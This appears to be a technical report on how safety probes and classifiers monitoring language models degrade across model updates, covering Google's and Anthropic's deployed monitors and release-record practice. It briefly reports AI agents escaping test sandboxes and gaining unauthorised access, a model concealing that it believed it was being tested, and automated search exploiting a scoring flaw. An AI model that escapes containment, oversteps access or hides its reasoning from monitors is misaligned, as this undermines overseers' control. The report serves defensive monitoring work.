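In the headline result, transferred probes keep at least 85% of the anchored probe's AUROC above chance. This share is calculated by subtracting 0.5 from both AUROCs and dividing the transferred probe's result by the anchored probe's. For mathematics, it is 0.280/0.318, or 88%. The 85% is an average for the two safety datasets with a chosen source, and the figure for BeaverTails alone is 81%. On two-option TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, transferred probes keep only 58% with the average source.

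Most of the TruthfulQA loss comes from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on it, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on these questions, at 55.8%. Across all 36 combinations of target and trivia dataset, probes almost always transferred better to models that answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

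Size had a similar effect. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one scored 0.505, which is about chance. Moving a probe to a more capable successor therefore looks safer than moving it to a smaller model, at least for questions of fact.

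Safety probes transferred less reliably to models from other families:

| Target | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, trained on the target | BeaverTails, transferred | BeaverTails, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.951 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.726 | 0.869 | 0.630 | 0.856 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.669 | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.852 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' responses were unsafe, so a test set of 200 contains about two to ten unsafe examples. But the transferred mathematics probes also failed on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the model did contain information that the transferred probe did not detect.

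Bakker and Louizos also moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes performed at about chance. Anchored probes did much better in three of the four safety comparisons (0.824 to 0.895), but the BeaverTails probe from Mistral scored 0.429 on Llama. A developer therefore cannot assume that a transferred probe works just because it can run on the new model.

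### After quantisation and fine-tuning

Replacing a model with an unrelated one is a harder test than most updates. Bakker and Louizos also followed Duan's method for testing probes after an update, using XSTest prompts and two Qwen2.5 models. They trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on 256 or 512 BeaverTails examples, half of which taught the model to refuse. The table gives the change in AUROC for frozen probes. The first two kinds of probe use one layer each, and their figures are averages over six layers. The last kind joins the same six layers.

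| Model | Update | Ordinary, one layer | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit quantisation | −0.036 | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8-bit quantisation | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adapters | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit quantisation | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
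| Qwen2.5-7B | Adapters | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The joined anchored probe lost the least in every case, but it's less clear that the anchors are the reason. Among single-layer probes, anchored ones were worse than ordinary ones after every adapter on the 7B model. The joined probe also uses six layers at once, and it wasn't compared with an ordinary probe trained on the same six layers joined together. Averaging over layers also includes poor layers that a developer would not have chosen. For instance, the losses from quantising the 3B model were concentrated in a single layer.

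In this test, the probe also compared the updated model's activations for a prompt with the original model's activations for the anchors, so a rotation of the activations would not have cancelled out. When Bakker and Louizos ran the anchors through the updated model too, the joined probe sometimes did worse. With 512 LoRA examples on the 3B model, its loss rose from 0.036 to 0.065. Replacing angles with plain cosines roughly doubled the losses on that model.

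The ordinary probes in Bakker and Louizos's test were also unusually fragile. They lost 0.05 to 0.10 on XSTest prompts, whereas Duan's probes for the same prompts mostly survived fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos tested only refusal training, so their design's advantage may be smaller after other updates.

### The threshold remains a problem

Besides AUROC, Bakker and Louizos report detection at a 10% false-positive rate. That setting allows ten times as many false alarms as a 1% target. Even so, detection fell much further than AUROC when probes moved between models:

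| Dataset | Anchored, same model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

Detection at a 1% false positive rate could be worse, but the test sets are too small to show it, since each has fewer than 200 safe responses and 1% is only one or two of them. The measure also fixes false positives at exactly 10% on the target model, which amounts to using each model's labels to set a new threshold. It is unknown how often a frozen anchored probe would raise false alarms at its old threshold, so a developer who uses this design still needs stored harmless examples from each new version.

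Transferred probes may be less sensitive to changes in prompt format. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the trivia prompt, ordinary probes for the correct answer lost 0.111 of AUROC on average, same-model anchored probes lost 0.081, and probes transferred from a chosen source changed by only 0.011. They suggest that probes fitted and used on the same model may rely on features that predict well but break easily. They call this interpretation tentative because they tested few prompt changes.

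An anchored probe also takes more computation than an ordinary one. On Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary linear probe takes about 8,000 operations per token. Comparing a vector of 131,072 numbers with 600 anchors takes about 157 million, roughly 1% of what the model itself uses. Using fewer anchors would reduce this, and on most of the trivia tasks 100 anchors did about as well as 300.

### Which checkpoint and which tokens to use

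A developer can also make an ordinary probe more portable by choosing which checkpoint to train it on. *The Base Case*, the anonymous submission on probes across training stages, concludes that safety probes trained on the base model best withstand post-training and fine-tuning. According to Shire and Kim, the study tested each checkpoint's probe unchanged on the other checkpoints and on fine-tuned versions of the final model. Base-model probes may hold up better because they cannot depend on features that post-training adds, which later training may be more likely to alter.

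Training a probe on the base model has two drawbacks. Thresholds in the study drifted most when the base model was updated, and the probe must go through that update before deployment, so the developer should set its threshold on the deployed checkpoint. The OLMo-3 results in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* suggest that the probe may also be less accurate than one fitted after post-training. A developer who can frequently refit the probe has less reason to accept that loss of accuracy.

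The tokens a probe reads also affect how well it works after a model update. *Represented but misread* tested authorship probes using d′, the gap between two classes' average scores in standard deviations. At positions within the text, moving a probe between base and post-trained models lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at every depth. At the last position, after the text, even probes trained and tested on the same model performed worse after post-training in four of the six model families. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ at that position fell by 0.52 on newspaper segments and 0.90 on textbook summaries. If safety properties behave like authorship, averaging over the user's text is safer than reading the last position for a probe that has to keep working after updates.

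### Training only the layers above the probe

A developer who controls the update can protect an ordinary probe completely. Each layer's activations depend only on the input and the layers below. If a probe uses layer 31 of an 80-layer model and training changes only layers 32 to 80, the probe's activations for any given text stay exactly the same. In the earlier algebra, δ is zero, so every score and flag also stays the same.

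The guarantee holds only if the token embeddings, tokeniser and chat template stay fixed and later compression does not change the lower layers. A probe that monitors responses will still give the same text the same score, but the updated model will write different texts. The guarantee does not cover a global anchored probe, because that probe also uses the upper layers.

The drawback is that 31 of the 80 layers cannot learn anything new. How much that matters depends on whether new skills need changes in the lower layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Zhou took a base model and a fine-tuned descendant and built all four combinations of their lower and upper layers. If the upper layers' training depends on the lower layers' training, the fine-tuned upper layers should have much less effect on top of the base model's lower layers.

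For OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, they did not. Its upper layers moved the margin in favour of the mathematical target by 3.43 logits even when they received the base model's activations, and the interaction between lower and upper layers was close to zero. (Logits are the model's scores for possible next tokens. A change of 3.43 in the gap between two tokens multiplies the odds between them by about 31.)

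This suggests that freezing the lower layers may be feasible for some updates. But OpenMath2's upper layers had been trained together with its lower ones, so the experiment does not show what a model would learn if its lower layers were frozen from the start. A margin on chosen tokens is also a narrower measure than accuracy on whole problems. The developer can freeze fewer layers by placing the probe at an earlier layer, if a probe there is accurate enough.

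### Penalising movement in chosen directions

A weaker constraint lets every layer learn but discourages changes that would affect the probe. Since an update changes a prompt's score by w·δ, the obvious penalty is

training loss = task loss + λ × (w·δ)²

averaged over the training prompts. It restricts movement along only one direction out of thousands, and the developer has to store just one old score per prompt. A larger λ holds the scores more tightly and leaves the model less freedom to learn.

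In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) used this kind of constraint to preserve refusals. A model's refusal direction is the direction in its activations that governs whether it refuses a request. They found that this direction drifts during instruction fine-tuning, and added a loss term that constrains how far each training example's activations extend along it. A suitable constraint reduced both the drift and the safety risks, but its initial form limited the model's overall performance. They then developed a refined version, which also helped stabilise the direction.

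*RefusalGuard* (2026) identifies two further changes during fine-tuning: the geometry around the refusal direction becomes distorted, and interference from the new task grows. Its training method preserves this geometry. Models fine-tuned this way resisted attacks about as well as the originals and remained competitive on the new task.

These results do not automatically carry over to probes, because holding the refusal direction in place helps a harmfulness probe only to the extent that the probe's direction overlaps with it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also move the best layer and token position for the refusal direction, so a penalty at the old layer alone could miss part of the change. In a version of Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned on medical data, the base model's direction was still useful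 at the new layer. Adding it there cut the success of GCG, an automated attack that appends optimised text to a request, from 31 to 4, although success on one other attack measure rose from 1.4 to 2.8.

A penalty also protects only the kinds of prompts on which the developer applies it. Shire and Kim showed, with a deliberate attack, that training can lower the scores for one harm category while the others stay steady. A developer who uses a penalty should test it in every category, using prompts that were not part of the training.

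Image-search engineers faced a similar problem when they replaced the network that turns pictures into embeddings, because they had to recompute every stored embedding. Backward-compatible training, which researchers proposed in 2020, trains the new network so that the old classifier also works on its embeddings:

training loss = new network's own loss + λ × old classifier's loss on the new embeddings

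For a safety component, the frozen probe would serve as the old classifier, and the developer would need labelled prompts during training. The two terms can conflict, since the best embeddings for the new task may not suit the old classifier. The developer would also have to fit a new probe afterwards, as with any training against a probe.

All these constraints require control over the training. A company that builds on another developer's model has to take each release as it comes.

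### Guards that take in only text

A guard that reads only text is the simplest portable component. If it checks user prompts, updating the underlying model doesn't change its scores, and its threshold stays valid as long as the traffic stays the same.

A guard that checks responses is less insulated from model updates. In Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, Llama Guard labelled as unsafe 2.0% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses to a set of BeaverTails prompts and 12.2% of Mistral-7B's to the same prompts. Replacing one model with the other would change the number of alarms and the kind of text the guard has to judge. Text-only guards can also fail when attackers change their methods. Shire and Kim cite work by Biswas in which detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or web page) gave poorly calibrated scores on attacks even before the attacks changed.

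The main drawback is computation:

| Component guarding Llama-3.1-8B | Approximate operations per token | Work after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 8,000 | Test, then re-set or refit if needed |
| Anchored probe, all layers, 600 anchors | 157 million | Run the anchors, then test and set a threshold |
| Text-only guard, 1 billion weights | 2 billion | None for prompts; test on new responses |
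| Text-only guard, 8 billion weights | 16 billion | The same |

The figure in the last row is about as much computation as the underlying model uses. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* also estimates that a comparably capable monitor can double the cost of running a model. Most of this computation goes to processing prompts, since input tokens make up the vast majority of tokens processed, according to Anthropic. A developer would have to weigh that continuing expense against occasional work on a probe, and frequent model updates favour the text-only guard.

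For some tasks, lacking access to activations is also a serious limitation. Bakker and Louizos's probes predicted which option a model would choose before it began its answer, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Internal access seems to matter less for judging whether a conversation is dangerous, since McKenzie and colleagues' best text-based monitor outperformed their best probe at a 1% false-positive rate.

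The two kinds of component can also work together. Llama Guard supplied the labels in Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, so a developer could use it to label a new model's responses and refit an ordinary probe without human labelling. Probes trained this way reached 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat, against 0.864 and 0.836 for anchored probes transferred from the best available source. The developer would have to generate and label about 600 responses per update, and the probe would learn the guard's mistakes. Refitting still looks better than transferring an anchored probe where a text-only guard already exists for the property, but anchored probes are more useful where labels are hard to get.

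Before choosing any of these designs, a developer should check how much the activations add beyond the text alone. Tsatsos recommends testing a text-only baseline alongside every probe, including on at least one dataset that the probe was not trained on. If a small text classifier does nearly as well on prompts, the developer can deploy it instead, since it needs little computation and does not depend on the underlying model.

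## What developers report from deployed systems

Google and Anthropic both use probes to protect commercial models and have published detailed results. Their probes are more elaborate than those in most drift experiments and can work alongside a language model that judges the text. The results cover accuracy and compute use on a particular model in far more detail than what happens to a probe when the company replaces that model.

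### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they can closely resemble requests for help defending a system, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. The probes use activations from the layer halfway through the model. Google DeepMind trained them on 3,175 prompts, including 1,969 attack requests.

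The main difficulty was prompt length, because the training prompts were short but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. To test long prompts, Google DeepMind surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Suppose 100 of the 900,000 tokens in a prompt belong to a harmful request. A probe that averages over all tokens gives the request about 0.01% of the weight. An attention probe that weights each of those 100 tokens 1,000 times as heavily as an ordinary token still gives the request only 10%. With the same weighting, the request would get 91% in a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

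Google DeepMind therefore tried designs based on the highest score in a prompt. A "MultiMax" probe scores every token with several sets of weights and adds up the highest score from each set. The "rolling" probe, which Google DeepMind selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average.

| Component | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged |
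|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Rolling probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.3% |

The MultiMax probe caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged long harmless prompts about 26 times as often as short ones, probably because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. A change in prompt length can therefore make a frozen threshold as unreliable as the worst model update that Shire and Kim measured. A developer whose users send long prompts needs many long prompts in the regression test, since the rolling probe's 1.2% rate comes from only ten false alarms among 812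 prompts.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory. A developer who chose this solution would probably pay that cost again with every refit.

### How Google chose the threshold

Google DeepMind did not fix a false-positive rate in advance. It chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on a validation set of 8,283 ordinary harmless prompts and 483 short attacks:

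(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

Under this rule, a rise of one percentage point in the false alarm rate counts as much as a rise of ten points in the share of attacks missed. An earlier version of the rule gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that version, the rolling design flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. It also missed 70% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, compared with 42% at a weight of 5.

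After a model update, a developer who uses this rule has to run labelled attacks as well as harmless prompts through the new model. The false-positive rate may also change with each update, because the best trade-off depends on how well the probe separates attacks from harmless prompts. Teams that need a stable false-positive rate would do better with a fixed target.

### Refitting and automated search

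Refitting one of these probes takes more than a single logistic regression. Google DeepMind trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. It recommends storing activations on disk so researchers can try many designs without running Gemini again. A new Gemini version would make those activations outdated.

Google DeepMind also automated part of the design work with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the ones that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the original probe and a perfect one, and produced a version of MultiMax without being given that design.

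Automated search would appeal to a developer who often has to refit probes, but it can exploit flaws in the scoring. Some of the early improvement in the probe search came from lucky random starting points. In a related search for attack prompts, AlphaEvolve produced prompts long enough to crash the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. A developer who automates refitting should therefore test the winning probe on data that the search never used.

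The paper does not identify which design Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, or give that design's flag rate on live traffic. It also reports no test of an old probe on a newer Gemini version, because the only changes it studies are in the prompts.

The paper comes closest to addressing model updates in an appendix, where Google DeepMind trained the same probe designs from scratch on another model, Gemma-2 9B. The best designs reached a median AUROC of about 0.975 on a range of public datasets, so the designs carried over, although the fitted weights did not. A linear probe trained with the same settings reached only 0.814, against 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. The paper attributes this gap to settings tuned for larger probes. A refitting procedure that works for one kind of probe may therefore work poorly for another.

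### Anthropic's first study of reused activations

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of reusing a Claude 3 Sonnet model's activations to detect prompts about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. One of their probes deals with long prompts by keeping a moving average of the token scores:

aₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × aₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the score of token t and aₜ is the average after that token. The highest average becomes the prompt's score. Suppose 97 tokens of a prompt score 0.1 and three consecutive ones score 0.9. The plain average is only 0.124, but the moving average climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8.

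This probe did better than a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's computation, but worse than one that used 9%. A retrained final layer did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. The moving-average probe did worse in Google's tests. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

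Cunningham and colleagues also used these components to screen prompts for a more expensive classifier. Either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance. The cost of such a two-stage system is

cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. At the study's illustrative costs of 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer, a tenfold saving requires f to stay below 9.9% and 5.75% respectively. Because f is a false-positive rate, an update that shifts the first stage's scores can wipe out the saving.

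Anthropic keeps the real costs confidential, and the study did not test attacks designed to evade these classifiers. It measured performance with a form of AUROC that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. This is closer to production needs than ordinary AUROC, but neither measure would show whether all the scores had shifted by the same amount.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

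Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every conversation while Claude is responding. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It then combines the two scores:

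final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

The probe uses activations from all of the model's layers. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, using fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. Freezing only the lower layers during an update would therefore not fully protect this probe.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the system with three text-only predecessors. An "exchange classifier" judges the prompt and response together. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

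| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

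Computation is about 40 times lower than with the single exchange classifier. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Only one vulnerability was found, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the measured rates of all three predecessors.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of "shadow deployment", in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The paper contrasts this rate with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system. But in the paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and both exchange-classifier systems refused less than the new system. Some refusals were presumably correct, so the share of traffic wrongly refused was below 0.05%.

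A shadow deployment is also a practical way to check a threshold after an update. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a sharp increase in flags would indicate that the component had become too strict. The number of flags would not show how many attacks the component had started to miss.

### How drift would affect a two-stage system

In the shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an update shifts them all.

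| Shift in probe scores | Traffic sent to the text classifier | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | |
| +1 | About 27% | Second stage costs five times as much |
| −1 | About 0.5% | Many attacks may never reach the text classifier |

An upward shift in the probe's scores would mostly increase computation, because the text classifier could still clear many of the extra conversations. But the probe's score also counts towards the final decision, so refusals would rise somewhat too. A downward shift is more dangerous because the text classifier, although it would work as well as before, would receive far less text to check.

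The share of traffic sent to the second stage can also give an early warning. On a service with a million conversations a day, sending 5.5% to the second stage means 55,000 conversations, while refusing 0.05% means 500. A developer could therefore detect a modest shift much sooner from the share sent to the second stage than from the refusal rate. However, that share could also change because users ask different things, and a failure in one small harm category might not change it noticeably.

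### Monitors that turn activations into text

Anthropic also uses monitors that describe a model's activations in words. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), such tools are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

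This tool depends on its model even more than a probe does, and replacing it means training two language models. After an update, a developer could check it without labels by measuring reconstruction error. But the earlier results on sparse autoencoders suggest caution, because overall reconstruction can be good even when the features that matter for safety have changed.

Anthropic is investing in these monitors because newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. This weakens the case for text-only guards, because a guard that depends on written reasoning can become less effective with a new release even if nobody has changed the guard.

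### What companies publish about retesting

In Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues ran their probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, while the production system uses activations from a newer version of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They do not report in the main text how well the old probe worked on the new model, or how Anthropic produced the new probe.

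Refitting the probe would not necessarily have required human labelling, because the training labels for the Sonnet 4 probe came from a classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. Training on more than about a quarter of the available conversations did not improve the probe.

Attack testing is the other part of revalidation that Anthropic has described. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers++, an effort that would be hard to repeat for every release, though automation could make it more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for attacking its classifiers and compared it with bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026. Anthropic lists as completed its goal of at least matching the bounty participants' collective ability to get past the classifiers. The goal as worded does not require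 Anthropic to repeat the tests when it changes the underlying model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, has an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of AI. The appendix includes a section on evaluations of automated offline monitoring. Such evaluations are most useful for judging an update's effect if they test the same monitor before and after it.

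Developers' reports are the best evidence that probes can run on production traffic with little extra compute, because only developers have that traffic. They don't reliably show how often updates cause failures, because companies choose which tests to publish and outsiders cannot repeat those that use private models and data. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI labs. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which could let them check results that the company does not publish.

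Even with full access, evaluators would face technical uncertainty. Many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Incidents involving missing safeguards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, but the monitor was not running.

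In the same month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. A configuration error in another organisation's test environment then gave the models access to the internet.

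These incidents show the harm that can follow when a safeguard is missing, but neither company attributes them to a model update or describes a probe that had stopped working. That kind of failure would be harder to recognise. If an update causes a probe to miss an attack, the miss looks like any other detection error unless someone runs the same prompt through the old model. A shortage of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that updates rarely break probes.

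A developer can check for both problems by running the regression test through the live system after each release and confirming that the right alerts reach staff.

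## Version pinning, release records and the rules that require revalidation

A regression test compares a component before and after a change, so the developer has to know what was in the system before the change and when the change happened. Version pinning makes this possible by keeping the underlying model, and everything else the component depends on, at exact versions until somebody deliberately changes them. A release record lists those versions so that another engineer can later rebuild the system or find out what has changed.

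A probe's score depends on the weights, chat template, tokeniser, numerical precision, layer, token positions and standardisation, so all of these need to be pinned. The threshold does too, because changing it can change the decision even when the score stays the same.

### A sample release record

The record below describes an imaginary deployment of a harmfulness probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2. The revision, model settings, layer and penalty match the ones Shire and Kim list for this model. The other entries are illustrative.

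| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, revision 63a8b08, with the SHA-256 hash of each file |
| Adapters | None |
| Configuration | Position-encoding base of 1,000,000; no limit on how far back attention reaches |
| Tokeniser | 32,000 tokens; file hash |
| Chat template and system text | Template hash; no system text |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit, no quantisation |
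| Serving software and hardware | Versions of the inference library and driver; type of GPU |
| Input limit | First 4,096 tokens |
| Layer and tokens | Layer 16, averaged over the user's message |
| Standardisation statistics | 4,096 averages and 4,096 standard deviations; file hash |
| Probe | Weights w and offset b; penalty setting of 0.003; hash of the 4,000 training prompts |
| Threshold | T = 2.15, for a 1% false-positive rate |
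| Calibration set | 5,000 harmless prompts with their scores; file hash |
| Last regression test | Date, model revision, false-positive rate, and detection rate for each harm category |
| Retirement | Last date on which the model and its software will be available; person responsible |

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical.

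### Why the record needs these fields

Version names are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2 halved a frozen probe's detection rate. But Shire and Kim found that the base models Mistral-7B v0.2 and v0.3 have bit-identical weights in all 289 arrays in the body of the network. Only the tables for input and output tokens grew, to fit a larger vocabulary. The file hashes differ in both cases, so a changed hash is a reason to run the regression test but does not show that the probe has failed.

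The configuration needs its own entry because it is usually in a separate file, which a hash of the weights does not cover. Between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the maximum input length in the configuration fell from 131,072 positions to 32,768. A setting may matter only for long inputs. Mistral-7B v0.1 limits the reach of attention to 4,096 tokens, and v0.2 has no such limit. Shire and Kim cut every prompt in their first phase to 512 tokens, so this difference could not affect their comparison of the two base models. It could affect a service that accepts prompts of 10,000 tokens, so the record includes the input limit.

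The chat template may matter even more. In three of the nine second-phase updates, the text around the user's message changed along with the weights. After these three updates, the frozen probes flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.4, 5.2 and 10.4 times as often as before. After the four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, the factor was between 1.0 and 1.14. Shire and Kim cannot tell how much of the increase came from the template, although the Phi update more than doubled the flag rate without changing the format. A developer who has saved the old template can often separate the effects of the template and the weights by running the new weights with the old template and then the new one.

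The layer number is also not enough to rebuild a probe. After the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1, Shire and Kim's token-averaged probe failed closed and their last-token probe failed open, even though both used the same layer and penalty. An engineer who knew only the layer could therefore build a probe that fails in the opposite direction from the original.

Choices made while fitting a probe also affect the result. When Shire and Kim kept near-duplicate prompts together while selecting each probe's layer and penalty, the selection changed in 10 of 20 cases, although AUROC on the held-out prompts differed by at most 0.0032. The penalty also affected how much AUROC frozen probes lost when the model changed. Across all the layers and models in the first phase, the largest drop was 0.106 with the selected penalties and 0.157 with the default one.

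Hardware seems to matter less. In Shire and Kim's hardware test, the false-positive rate barely changed, although the activations on the two types of GPU were identical at only one of 17 layers and differed by up to 0.156 at the others. These differences exceeded the limit of 0.0001 they had set in advance, so they repeated part of their fine-tuning study with both models on the same type of GPU. None of their registered verdicts changed, and the hardware changed AUROC by at most 0.00002. On this evidence, which comes from one model, a developer should record the type of GPU but need not treat a new type like a new model.

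Numerical precision deserves more caution, because Duan's tests of quantisation did not include a frozen threshold.

### Checking the record automatically

Stored data can also become corrupted. Shire and Kim found 15 faulty files of stored activations in their working copy. Eight were empty, one was cut short and six contained another file's data. They replaced each one from an archive and checked it against a list of hashes. None of their recorded results had used a faulty file. A regression test that used a file with the wrong data could compare the new model's activations with those from different prompts.

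Shire and Kim had no record of how they had produced 14 of the 21 activation files behind four of the main comparisons and the hardware test. The only evidence for the type of GPU behind those files is one line in a later verification record. Their records list software package versions only from 25 September 2026, too late to cover the activations of the first phase. Software that records these details whenever it produces a file would avoid both gaps.

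The record can list identifiers and hashes instead of the test prompts themselves. Shire and Kim published only identifiers and hashes for their datasets. A developer can keep the prompts in restricted storage, which protects users' privacy and makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for the test.

The serving software can compare every file's hash with the record each time it starts. It can also score a few dozen stored prompts and compare the results with saved scores, which would reveal changes in libraries or settings that the hashes don't cover. This second comparison should allow small differences, because a new GPU alone can change the activations slightly. If either check fails, the software can alert staff and send traffic to a text-only guard until somebody investigates.

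### Self-hosted and hosted models

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can keep the weights indefinitely. The practical limits are that hardware wears out and serving software eventually needs security fixes. A customer using a model through another company's service can keep a version only until that company retires it.

Customers of hosted language models normally receive text, not activations, so they cannot run their own probe on the model. The host has to build, pin and test any probe. The retirement of a hosted model still affects customers who build classifiers on its embeddings, use it as a text-only guard, or use it to label training examples for a probe.

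A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one version of a hosted model, called a snapshot, while an alias can move from one version to another. Google recommends using a specific stable model for most production applications, but it says only that stable models "usually don't change", which is not a guarantee. An alias such as gemini-flash-latest moves with every new release of that kind of model, and Google gives customers two weeks' notice by email. Google's cloud service also has "auto-updated" aliases, which point to the newest stable version. Developers who use an alias accept updates on the provider's schedule.

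| Company | Minimum notice of retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants; previews may get as little as two weeks | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Anthropic's *Model deprecations* | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
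| Google, Gemini API | Two weeks for preview models | Not given |

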